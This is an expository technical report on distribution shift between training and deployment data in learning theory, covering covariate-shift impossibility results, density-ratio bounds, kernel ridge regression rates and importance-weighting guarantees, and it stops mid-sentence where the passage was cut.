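# Bounds on the shift between training and deployment data, and the guarantees they support

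## Why a guarantee about deployment needs an assumption about the shift

Statistical learning theory studies how well a predictor fitted to a sample of data will do on data outside the sample. Its main results are generalization guarantees, theorems showing that, with enough training examples, the error on new examples will very probably fall below a stated level. The classical theorems assume that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, but in practice they often do not. This mismatch is usually called distribution shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples. A spam filter may be trained on mail sent to one set of addresses and then used on somebody else's mail. A part-of-speech tagger may be trained on only the few genres of text that its makers had the resources to label. A guarantee can still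 hold under distribution shift only if something limits how large the shift is. Theorists have proposed several such limits, and each supports a different theorem and requires a different amount of training data.

### Distributions, risk and hypothesis classes

The training examples come from the training distribution P, also called the source. Once the predictor is in use, its inputs come from the deployment distribution Q, also called the target. A hypothesis h is a rule that gives every input a label, and a hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner chooses from. The risk of h is its expected loss under a stated distribution. With yes-or-no labels, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk R_P(h) is the probability that h errs on an input from P, and R_Q(h) is the same probability for Q. The user cares about R_Q(h), but the training data provide information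 about R_P(h).

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of a learner that receives the height and weight of randomly chosen men, each marked as being of medium build or not, and has to recover the rule. If medium build means a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", the true rule is a rectangle in the plane of heights and weights. A learner whose hypothesis class H consists of all such rectangles is in the realizable case, which means that some hypothesis in H makes no errors. In the agnostic case, we don't assume that such a hypothesis exists, and the learner only tries to do nearly as well as the best one in H.

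Because H contains infinitely many rectangles, we measure its flexibility by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) rather than its size. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain either, both or neither of two points, but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4, and half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1.

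### The classical guarantee

The simplest version concerns a finite class in the realizable case. The learner returns any hypothesis that agrees with all m training examples. Blumer and colleagues show that if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned hypothesis has error at most ε. The smallest m that suffices is the sample complexity.

The proof starts with a bad hypothesis, meaning one with error above ε. It disagrees with the true rule on some region of inputs, and a random example lands in that region with probability more than ε. All m examples therefore miss the region with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). At most |H| hypotheses are bad, so the chance that any of them agrees with all the data is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

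With a million hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 13.82 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.01 gives about 1,842 examples. At that sample size, a single bad hypothesis survives with probability one in a hundred million, so the probability that at least one of a million survives is at most 1%. A class of a billion hypotheses needs only about 690 more examples.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension d replaces the logarithm of the class size. Blumer and colleagues prove that a sample of max[(4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε)] suffices, which is about d/ε up to constants and a logarithm. For the rectangles, with ε and δ still at 0.01, this is roughly 33,100 examples. Much of that number comes from the looseness of a general-purpose argument, since the same paper proves directly that about 2,400 are enough for a learner that draws the tightest rectangle around the positive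 examples. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues) proves that no learner can do better than order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in general, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives a learner that reaches this rate without the extra logarithm. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name for this kind of guarantee.) The agnostic case has a rate of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews, so at ε = 0.01 it needs about 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants.

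Theorists call these results distribution-free because the theorems hold for every P, but in each case the error is measured on the same P that supplies the training examples. The proof uses this only once, to claim that a random training example lands in a bad hypothesis's region of disagreement with probability more than ε. The probability of that region is both the error on new data and the chance that one training example reveals the error. If the new data come from Q instead, these are two separate probabilities, and the theorem doesn't relate them. Suppose the region has probability 2% under Q but only 0.01% under P. Then the probability that 1,842 training examples all miss it is about 83%, and the learner may well return a hypothesis with twice the error that the theorem seemed to allow. If the region has probability zero under P, no number of training examples will reveal the error.

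### The red corner pixel

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a small example of the zero-probability case. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo but yellow in deployment. One hypothesis classifies each photo by the animal. Another computes "animal XOR pixel colour", which gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both hypotheses have risk 0 on the training distribution, but the second is wrong on every deployment photo, so its risk there is 1, while the first still has risk 0. A larger training sample cannot distinguish them, because every photo drawn from P has a red pixel.

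Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody expects a real image classifier to fail like this, but they object that the classical theorems cannot explain why it doesn't. They argue that whether the XOR rule is needlessly complicated depends on how one describes hypotheses, and they illustrate this with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. If "grue" means green until some future date and blue afterwards, then every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Grue looks contrived to an English speaker, but "green" would look contrived to someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until the date, green afterwards). Similarly, one can parameterize a hypothesis class so that the XOR rule is simple and "cat" is complicated. What happens in deployment then depends on which of the hypotheses that fit the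 training data the learner prefers by default, and Aaronson and colleagues' own theorems build in a preference for hypotheses that use few features of the input.

The other remedy is to restrict Q, so that P cannot hide an error that matters under Q.

### Covariate shift is not enough

Papers most often assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same: p(y|x) = q(y|x) for every x, while p(x) and q(x) differ. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to Shimodaira (2000). Changes over time, biased sampling and changes of context can all shift the inputs in this way, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

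The red-pixel example satisfies covariate shift, because a cat with a yellow pixel in the corner of its photo is still a cat. So covariate shift is not enough by itself to guarantee performance in deployment. The 2010 paper by Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál shows that it is still not enough when combined with other assumptions that one might have expected to make it sufficient.

Their learner receives labelled examples from P and, unlike the classical learner, unlabelled inputs from Q. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its risk under Q is within ε of the lowest risk that any hypothesis in H achieves there. Ben-David and colleagues consider covariate shift together with two other assumptions. The first is that the input distributions are close, in a distance that compares P and Q only on regions where two hypotheses in H disagree. The second is that the joint error λ is small, where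 λ is the smallest sum R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single hypothesis h in H achieves. A small λ means that at least one hypothesis in H has low risk under both P and Q.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" proves that covariate shift plus a small distance is not enough for a guarantee about deployment, and neither is covariate shift plus a small λ. A small distance and a small λ together are enough, by a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer, Crammer and Pereira published in 2006, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

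Both proofs build two situations that look identical to the learner but require opposite answers. An example for the pair "covariate shift and small distance" uses 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 999 (a number chosen here for illustration). P is uniform over the odd-numbered points and Q over the even-numbered ones. The hypotheses are thresholds, which answer 1 to the left of some cut and 0 to the right, so any two of them disagree on an interval. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the probabilities that P and Q give it differ by at most 1/500. By this measure the distributions are almost the same. Every odd point has label 0, and the even points have either all label 0 or all label 1. Covariate shift holds in both situations, because in each a single rule labels all 1,000 points. The learner receives labelled odd points and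 unlabelled even points, and these data are the same in both situations. Whatever classifier it produces, its two possible deployment risks add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The theorem is accordingly that for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, some labelling rule makes the deployment risk at least 1/2, the risk of tossing a coin, with probability at least 1/2. In the situation with opposite labels λ is 0.998, so a cap on λ below that value would exclude it.

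For the pair "covariate shift and small λ", suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.97 to 0.99 and label 1 everywhere else. All deployment inputs fall between 0.99 and 1, on points interleaved with the training points as before, and their labels are either all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the hypothesis that always answers 1 has training error 0.02 and deployment error 0. If they are all 0, the threshold at 0.97 has training error 0.01 and deployment error 0. So λ is at most 0.02 in both cases, and the learner again cannot tell them apart. The distance is large here because the interval from 0.99 to 1 has probability 0.01 under P and 1 under Q.

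Reweighting the training examples to resemble the deployment inputs, a popular fix, can also fail in this construction. Minimizing error on the unweighted training data selects the threshold at 0.97 and predicts 0 throughout the last hundredth. Reweighting concentrates on the training examples in that hundredth, which are all labelled 1, and therefore predicts 1 there. Each method is perfect in one situation and wrong on every input in the other. Methods that learn a representation in which the two sets of inputs look alike have the same problem, because this similarity does not supply labels where the training data have none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point in its treatment of mismatched supports.

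No deployment input in these examples ever occurs in training, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the phenomenon remains if each missing point is given some very small training probability. This is right for any fixed sample size, since a region with a training probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear among a few thousand examples. They add that realistic domains are far larger than any sample, so the same input rarely appears in both the training and the deployment data, and almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. However, the construction requires training probabilities that can be as small as one likes. If no deployment input could be more than, say, ten times rarer in training, a large enough sample would reveal the labels. In a follow-up paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target* (2012), Ben-David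 and Urner found that the samples must still be large, though most of the data can be unlabelled inputs from Q.

### Ratios and distances

A limit on the shift can take a multiplicative or an additive form. The multiplicative form caps how many times likelier anything is under one distribution than under the other. If the labelling rule stays fixed and q(x)/p(x) never exceeds B, then

R_Q(h) ≤ B · R_P(h),

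which follows from an inequality in Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*. The additive form caps a distance between P and Q, and the 2006 bound is of this kind:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + λ + distance(P, Q).

The two bounds behave differently as training improves. Suppose B = 5, the distance is 0.05 and λ is 0. With a training risk of 1%, the multiplicative and additive bounds are nearly the same, at 5% and 6%. With a training risk of 0.01%, they are 0.05% and 5.01%. More training data can push the multiplicative bound towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the distance in the additive bound. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound with the same structure, in which one term shrinks as the sample grows but the terms for the distance and for any change in the labelling rule do not.

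Additive limits also allow some shifts that multiplicative limits rule out. If 1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training, and the rest follow P, no finite B exists and the multiplicative bound gives no guarantee. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, is only 0.01.

The literature uses ratios in both directions, so this report gives each direction its own name. The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is how much likelier an input x is in deployment than in training, and large values are bad. The weight ratio P(E)/Q(E) divides the probability of an event E in training by its probability in deployment. Its smallest value over the events considered is the one that matters, and small values are bad. If the corner pixel is never yellow in training and always yellow in deployment, then for the event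 "the corner pixel is yellow", P(E) is 0 and Q(E) is 1, so the weight ratio is 0 and the density ratio has no finite cap.

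## A cap on the density ratio

The simplest multiplicative limit is a single number B that the density ratio never exceeds. The ratio is B-bounded if

q(x)/p(x) ≤ B for every input x.

B cannot be below 1, because p and q both sum to 1, so q cannot be smaller than p everywhere. It equals 1 only when P and Q are the same. Summing q(x) ≤ B·p(x) over the inputs in an event E gives Q(E) ≤ B·P(E), so any event with zero probability in training also has zero probability in deployment.

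Suppose 10% of a classifier's training photos and 50% of its deployment photos were taken at night. Suppose also that night photos have the same distribution in training and deployment, as do day photos. The density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night photo and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a day photo, so B = 5.

Even if every deployment input can also occur in training, the density ratio may have no finite cap B. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) gives the example of two normal distributions with mean 0, where the variance is 0.9 in training and 1 in deployment. The density ratio is only 1.56 at x = 3, but it is about 245 at x = 10 and keeps growing. B must bound the ratio at every input, even though inputs as large as 10 practically never occur.

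### The factor-B argument

Let ℓ(x) be the expected loss of a hypothesis h at the input x. Under covariate shift, ℓ(x) is the same in training and deployment, so

R_Q(h) = Σ q(x)·ℓ(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)]·p(x)·ℓ(x)

≤ B·Σ p(x)·ℓ(x) = B·R_P(h).

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. The argument requires only that losses are never negative. In general, we can't improve the factor B. If the photo classifier has a training error of 1% and all its mistakes are on night photos, it gets 10% of night photos wrong, and its deployment error is 5%, exactly B times the training error. If it instead makes mistakes at the same rate on day and night photos, its deployment error is still 1%.

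For a learner in the realizable case, the inequality turns directly into a sample size. To get the deployment error below ε, it is enough to get the training error below ε/B, so for a finite class

m ≥ B·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples suffice. This repairs the step of the classical proof that broke under distribution shift. A hypothesis with deployment error above ε disagrees with the true rule on a region that has probability more than ε under Q, and therefore more than ε/B under P, so a large enough training sample will probably hit it. The learner doesn't have to do anything differently, or even know B. Only the person who decides how much data to collect needs it.

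With a million hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.01, the classical theorem requires 1,842 examples. The table shows how this number grows with B, alongside the bound on deployment error for a hypothesis with 2% training error.

| B | Examples that suffice for 1% deployment error (realizable) | Bound on deployment error when training error is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,842 | 2% |
| 10 | about 18,400 | 20% |
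| 50 | about 92,100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | about 1.84 million | 100% |

For infinite classes, the number of examples needed is again roughly proportional to B. The learner that draws the tightest rectangle needs about 24,000 examples at B = 10 instead of 2,400. The general VC formula grows slightly faster, from 33,100 to about 437,000, because of its logarithm.

### Why more data do not help in the agnostic case

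More data can push the training error as low as we like in the realizable case, but in the agnostic case the training error cannot go below that of the best hypothesis in the class. If that hypothesis has a training error of 2% and B = 50, the bound on deployment error is 50 × 2% = 100%, which is vacuous no matter how large the sample is.

The actual deployment error can be this bad too. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is wrong exactly on a region A that holds 2% of the training inputs, and h₂ is wrong exactly on a separate region that holds 3%. All deployment inputs fall in A, with the same relative frequencies as in training, so the density ratio is 1/0.02 = 50 inside A and 0 outside. A learner that minimizes training error tends to choose h₁, which is wrong on every deployment input, although h₂ makes no deployment errors. A larger sample only makes this choice more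 likely. Reweighting the training examples by the density ratio would lead the learner to choose h₂ but would increase the variance, by an amount that the next section works out.

Part of the problem is that the factor B multiplies all of the training risk, including the unavoidable error from random noise in the labels. Regression theory can separate this error from the learner's own.

### Kernel ridge regression

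In regression the label is a number. Ma and colleagues assume that y = f\*(x) + noise, where f\* is the same function in training and deployment and the noise has variance about σ². They measure how far the learned function f̂ is from f\*, rather than from the noisy labels:

error_Q = E_Q[(f̂(x) − f\*(x))²].

The factor-B argument also applies to this squared distance and gives error_Q ≤ B·error_P. The right-hand side now goes to zero as the training data grow, as long as the learner can recover f\* from them. Ma and colleagues get a better result by including B in the analysis of the learner itself.

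They take f\* from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that are weighted sums of basis functions, f = Σ θ_j φ_j. Each basis function φ_j has an eigenvalue μ_j, and the eigenvalues decrease. The squared norm ‖f‖² = Σ θ_j²/μ_j measures how rough f is, since weight on a basis function with a small eigenvalue makes the norm large. Kernel ridge regression chooses the f that minimizes

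(1/n)·Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖²

over the n training examples. A larger λ produces a smoother function. The examples all count equally, and the density ratio doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

Their Theorem 1 covers every B-bounded shift and every λ ≥ 10κ²/n, where κ² is a cap on Σ μ_j φ_j(x)² over all inputs:

error_Q ≤ 4λB‖f\*‖² + 80σ²B·(log n / n)·Σ μ_j/(μ_j + λB).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 28(κ²/λ)·e^(−nλ/16κ²) − n^(−10). At the smallest permitted λ, this expression is negative, so it guarantees nothing. It becomes useful once λ is around 16κ²·log n/n or larger.

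The term 4λB‖f\*‖² is the squared bias, the error that the penalty causes by pulling f̂ towards smoother functions. The other term is the variance, which comes from fitting noise. The sum inside it roughly counts the basis functions with μ_j far above λB, since each of these adds nearly 1 and those with μ_j far below λB add nearly 0.

If we write t = λB, the bound becomes

4t‖f\*‖² + 80σ²·(B log n / n)·Σ μ_j/(μ_j + t),

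in which B appears only in the combination B/n. The condition λ ≥ 10κ²/n becomes t ≥ 10κ²B/n, which has B/n in it too. So apart from the logarithm, learning from n examples under a B-bounded shift has the same bound as learning from n/B examples without any shift.

The proof compares how much the inputs vary under P and under Q. Ma and colleagues choose the basis so that E_Q[φφᵀ] is the identity, where φ(x) is the vector of all the basis functions at x. This average over Q equals an average over P weighted by the density ratio. Replacing the ratio by its cap B can only make the average larger, so B·E_P[φφᵀ] is at least the identity. The training inputs therefore have at least 1/B as much variation in every direction as the deployment inputs. They then show that, with λ large enough, the sample matrix plus the penalty is probably at least half of its expected value. Putting both facts into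 the exact formula for the ridge estimate gives the bias and variance terms.

### The rates, and what the learner needs to know

How fast the error falls depends on how fast the eigenvalues do. Corollary 1 works out two cases, with ‖f\*‖ = 1. If only D eigenvalues are nonzero, as in linear or polynomial regression, the choice λ = σ²D·log n/n gives

error_Q ≤ c·σ²·B·D·log n / n,

where c is a constant. If the eigenvalues fall like j^(−2α) for some α > 1/2, as they do for many spline kernels, the choice λ = B^(−1/(2α+1))·(σ²·log n/n)^(2α/(2α+1)) gives

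error_Q ≤ c·(σ²·B·log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1)).

With α = 1 and the logarithm left out, the error is proportional to (B/n)^(2/3). At a fixed sample size, a shift with B = 1,000 multiplies the error by 100, and reversing that increase takes a thousand times as much data. The right λ is a tenth of its value without the shift, because the training data carry less information in some directions, where the original penalty would flatten the function too much.

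A learner that ignored the shift would keep the larger λ, and its bias term would be proportional to B·n^(−2/3) instead of (B/n)^(2/3). At B = 1,000 this term is ten times larger, and reducing it to its level without shift would take about 32,000 times as much data rather than 1,000 times. Applying the factor-B argument to the ordinary training guarantee gives the same B·n^(−2/3) rate, so the better rate comes from tuning λ to the shift.

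To choose λ for ridge regression, we therefore need B but not the density ratio at any particular input. If we only know that B is at most 20, we can use 20, and the guarantee for B = 20 holds. With finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, we don't need B either, because the formula for λ in that case doesn't include it. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) extends the result to a wider family of regularized methods that includes kernel ridge regression. A uniform cap on the density ratio is again enough for the unweighted methods to reach the best possible rate.

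Feng, He and colleagues, in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, extend the analysis to other losses, including those for classification and for predicting quantiles. They describe their rates as matching the optimal ones. The printed rates do match in how they depend on the sample size, but they contain B² where those of Ma and colleagues contain B. At B = 10, the guarantee with B² requires 100 times as much data as without a shift, instead of 10 times.

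*Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* object that Ma and colleagues assume uniformly bounded basis functions, an assumption that is hard to verify. The criticism is fair for their theorem on unbounded density ratios, but their Theorem 1 requires only that κ² is finite.

### Why the factor B is unavoidable

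Ma and colleagues also prove a lower bound, their Theorem 2. For every B there is a B-bounded pair P and Q on which every estimator, for some f\* with norm at most 1, has expected error of at least

c·min over t of [t + σ²·B·K(t)/n],

where K(t) is roughly the number of eigenvalues above t. For kernels whose eigenvalues fall regularly, including both cases above, this equals the ridge guarantee up to constants and a factor of log n. Statisticians call an estimator with this property minimax optimal, meaning that no other estimator has a substantially better worst case.

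In the construction, a deployment input is a sequence of random signs, +1 or −1, and f\* is a linear function of them. A training input is a sequence of the same kind with probability 1/B, and otherwise it is all zeros. Every linear function equals 0 at the all-zero input, so the label there is pure noise. With B = 100, only about 100 of 10,000 training examples provide information about f\*, and no estimator can overcome this by weighting or regularizing the data.

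This is a worst case over all B-bounded shifts, and many shifts with the same B are much easier. For example, the density ratio might reach B only on a small set of inputs that hardly matter in deployment. Ma and colleagues leave the analysis of a fixed pair P and Q to future work.

### Why constrained least squares can fail

Ridge regression penalizes the norm of f. If we know that ‖f\*‖ ≤ 1, we can instead minimize the training error over all functions with norm at most 1. This constrained least-squares method is also minimax optimal without a shift, but Ma and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that it can be sub-optimal under a B-bounded shift, even though the constraint is correct.

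In their counterexample, each input has n coordinates, where n is the number of training examples. The jth basis function is the jth coordinate, with eigenvalue 1/j², and the noise has variance 1. In deployment, every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training inputs are the same except that the first coordinate is 0 with probability 1 − 1/B. The true function is f\*(x) = x₁, which has norm 1, the largest norm allowed.

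The other coordinates don't help with prediction, but they can fit some of the noise in the training labels. The constrained learner can give them weight only by taking some away from x₁. Lowering the coefficient on x₁ from 1 to 1 − s raises the training error by only about s²/B, since x₁ is zero in most training examples, and fitting the noise reduces the training error by more than that. In deployment x₁ is never zero, so the same change raises the error by s². Ma and colleagues prove that the resulting deployment error is at least of order B³/n².

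Ridge regression puts no hard limit on the norm of its estimate, so it can fit a little noise and still keep most of the weight on x₁. In Ma and colleagues' simulations of this example, with 8,000 to 128,000 training points, the squared norm of the ridge estimate kept growing as B increased. To do well here, a learner has to search a larger set of functions than the smallest one known to contain the true function.

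The theorem covers values of B from about (log n)² to about n^(2/3), but it shows a gap only when B is above n^(4/7), where the constrained method's lower bound, B³/n², is larger than the ridge rate, (B/n)^(2/3). For smaller B, it leaves open whether the constrained method is any worse. With a million examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap holds for B between about 2,700 and 10,000. At B = 10,000, x₁ is nonzero in only about 100 of the training examples. The lower bound for the constrained method is then of order 1, which is as bad as always predicting zero, while the ridge rate is about 0.05.

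### When the model is correct

All of these guarantees use the cap to ensure that every kind of deployment input appears often enough in training. A learner with the right model may not need that coverage. If y is known to be a linear function of x plus noise, examples with x between 0 and 1 are enough to predict y at x = 10, where there are no training examples.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Their model has d parameters, and it is correct (or well-specified) if some setting β\* of them gives the true distribution of labels for every input. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training labels most probable, without weighting the examples. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that this is the best choice among weighted versions of the method as the sample grows without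 limit. Ge and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite samples and compare maximum likelihood with every possible estimator.

Their measure of the shift is built from the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from β\*. Let I_P be this matrix for training inputs and I_Q the one for deployment inputs. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the deployment risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

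c·Tr(I_Q·I_P⁻¹)·log(d/δ) / n,

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The inverse I_P⁻¹ describes how uncertain the training data leave each parameter, and I_Q describes how much a mistake in each parameter costs in deployment. Without a shift the trace is d. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do better than order Tr(I_Q·I_P⁻¹)/n in the worst case over parameters near a given point.

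Ge and colleagues work out the trace for linear regression. If training inputs are standard normal in d dimensions and deployment inputs are normal with mean a and variance s² in each direction, the trace is ‖a‖² + s²d. With d = 10 and s = 1, moving the deployment mean by 5 in one direction raises the trace from 10 to 35, so the learner needs about 3.5 times as much data. The density ratio is then about 270,000 at the centre of the deployment distribution and has no finite cap, so the factor-B argument gives no guarantee.

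When the density ratio is capped at B, the trace is at most B·d. As in the kernel proof, replacing the ratio by B inside the average shows that I_Q is at most B·I_P. The worst-case rate is therefore the same as for ridge regression with d basis functions, up to logarithmic factors.

Even when the model is correct, the training data must make I_P invertible. I_P has no inverse when the training inputs never vary in some direction that matters to the model. In the red-pixel example, if the model had a separate parameter for pixel colour, photos whose pixel is always red would give no information about that parameter.

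The guarantee also holds only above a threshold sample size. In the linear example, the threshold is about 710, times a constant and a logarithm. For logistic regression with deployment inputs shifted by a distance r, it is d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is 650,000 for d = 10 and r = 2. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may not be tight. The sample-size requirement also explains why their result is compatible with the failure of constrained least squares. The counterexample there has as many coordinates as training examples, so their theorem does not cover it.

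Ge and colleagues argue that it is becoming more realistic to assume a correct model, because modern models are large enough to represent almost any true distribution. However, the sample sizes their theorem requires rise with the number of parameters, so enlarging a model to bring it closer to being correct also makes the theorem harder to apply. A model with more parameters than training examples doesn't meet the requirement.

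If the model is wrong, unweighted maximum likelihood can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Suppose the truth is y = x² plus normal noise, and we fit a straight line. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, so B is only 10. With unlimited data the fitted line is x − 1/6, whose mean squared distance from the true curve in deployment is about 0.015. The best line for the deployment inputs has a mean squared distance of about 0.0000006. Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can find the best fit in such cases if each example is weighted by its density ratio, but their guarantee again assumes a cap on that ratio.

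## A cap on the second moment of the density ratio

In the straight-line example, most of the training inputs came from a range that doesn't matter in deployment. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each training example in proportion to its density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The weighting adds variance, which depends on the average of w² rather than on the largest value of w. A cap on this average, the second moment, therefore supports guarantees even for some shifts that have no finite B.

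### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Suppose we know w(x) at every training input. The weighted training error of a hypothesis h is

R̂_w(h) = (1/n)·Σ w(x_i)·ℓ(x_i),

where ℓ(x) is the loss of h at x. Each term has the expected value

Σ p(x)·[q(x)/p(x)]·ℓ(x) = Σ q(x)·ℓ(x) = R_Q(h),

so the weighted training error is an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk. In the photo example, each night photo counts 5 times and each day photo 0.56 times, and the night photos, 10% of the sample, carry half of the weight. The cancellation works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is, so weighting does nothing for the red-pixel example.

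An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single sample. If losses lie between 0 and 1, its variance is

(1/n)·(E_P[w²ℓ²] − R_Q(h)²) ≤ V²/n, where V² = E_P[w(x)²]

is the second moment of the density ratio. Without a shift V² is 1, so n weighted examples are worth roughly n/V² examples from deployment. This number is the effective sample size. For the photos, V² = 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56² ≈ 2.8, and 10,000 training photos are worth about 3,600 deployment photos.

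People often compute the effective sample size from the observed weights as (Σw_i)²/Σw_i². Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, show that this value lies between 1 and n and that its ratio to n converges to 1/V² as n grows.

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, the density ratio is 50 on 2% of the training inputs and 0 on the rest, so V² = 0.02 × 50² = 50. With weighting, the learner chooses h₂ as soon as one training example falls in that 2%. But only about 200 of 10,000 examples have nonzero weight, so the estimated deployment risk of h₁ (truly 1) has a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.0014 for its unweighted training error.

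Since the average of w under P is 1, the variance of w is V² − 1. This is also the chi-squared divergence of Q from P, the sum of (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x) over all inputs. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) uses the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead, which is log₂ V².

The second moment V² also equals E_Q[w(x)], the average density ratio over deployment inputs, so it is never above B and can be far below it. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of deployment inputs but only one in a million training examples, and the ratio is close to 1 everywhere else. Then B is 1,000, but V² is only about 0.001 × 1,000 + 1 = 2.

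### Two Gaussian cases

Let the training inputs be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs normal with mean Δ and variance 1. The density ratio is exp(Δx − Δ²/2), which has no finite cap for any Δ other than 0. Its second moment is nevertheless finite:

V² = E_Q[exp(Δx − Δ²/2)] = exp(Δ²).

| Δ | V² | What 100,000 training examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 36,800 |
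| 2 | 55 | about 1,830 |
| 3 | 8,100 | about 12 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | about 0.01 |

This collapse may not be visible in the observed weights. At Δ = 3, inputs above 5 contribute 84% of the second moment, but about 97% of samples of size 100,000 contain no such input. The effective sample size we compute from the weights will therefore usually be much higher than 12.

Cortes and colleagues point out that the estimate fails in a different way for still larger shifts. At Δ = 10, a training input has a weight below 1 unless it exceeds 5. In a typical sample, the weighted error of every hypothesis is therefore close to zero, even for one that is always wrong. Dividing the weights by their sum corrects the scale, but the largest weight then dominates the rest.

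For the second case, let both means be 0, and let the deployment variance be r times the training variance. The second moment is

V² = 1/√(r(2 − r)) for r < 2,

and it is infinite for r ≥ 2, because w² then grows at least as fast as the training density shrinks. The earlier example with variances of 0.9 and 1 has r = 1.11 and V² = 1.006, so the shift costs less than 1% of the sample even though the density ratio has no cap. At r = 1.9, V² is still only 2.3.

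Cortes and colleagues consider two distributions with the same centre, where the standard deviation is 1 in training and 10 in deployment. Even with the same centre, the most extreme of n training inputs lies near √(2 ln n) and has a weight of order n^0.99, so a few points largely determine which hypothesis the learner picks.

They also simulate the problem in two dimensions. The deployment distribution is an even mixture of two Gaussians centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the training distribution is an even mixture centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points inside the unit circle are positive, and the learner chooses among lines tangent to the circle. The second moment is finite only when the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the deployment one. At a ratio of 0.75, weighted learning succeeds fairly quickly, but at 0.3 the test error averages close to 50% over 40 runs, even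 with 5,000 training points.

### Guarantees for weighted learning

For bounded weights and a finite hypothesis class, Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2B·L/(3n) + √(2V²·L/n), where L = ln|H| + ln(1/δ).

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value, given the variance of the terms and their largest possible size. V² bounds the variance and B bounds the size. A union bound then extends the result to all of H, as in the classical proof.

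In this bound, the term with the largest weight B shrinks as 1/n, and only the term with the second moment V² shrinks as slowly as 1/√n. In the example with B = 1,000 and V² = 2, a million hypotheses and a million training examples give a gap of 0.012 + 0.009 = 0.021 at 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only B, gives a gap of about 3, which is vacuous.

This guarantee also works in the agnostic case, where the factor-B argument failed, because the gap between weighted error and deployment risk shrinks to zero as n grows. A learner that minimizes the weighted error therefore approaches the lowest deployment risk in H.

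When the weights have no cap, Cortes and colleagues assume only that V² is finite and that w is never exactly zero. Let d be the pseudo-dimension of the losses, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions and equals it for yes-or-no labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

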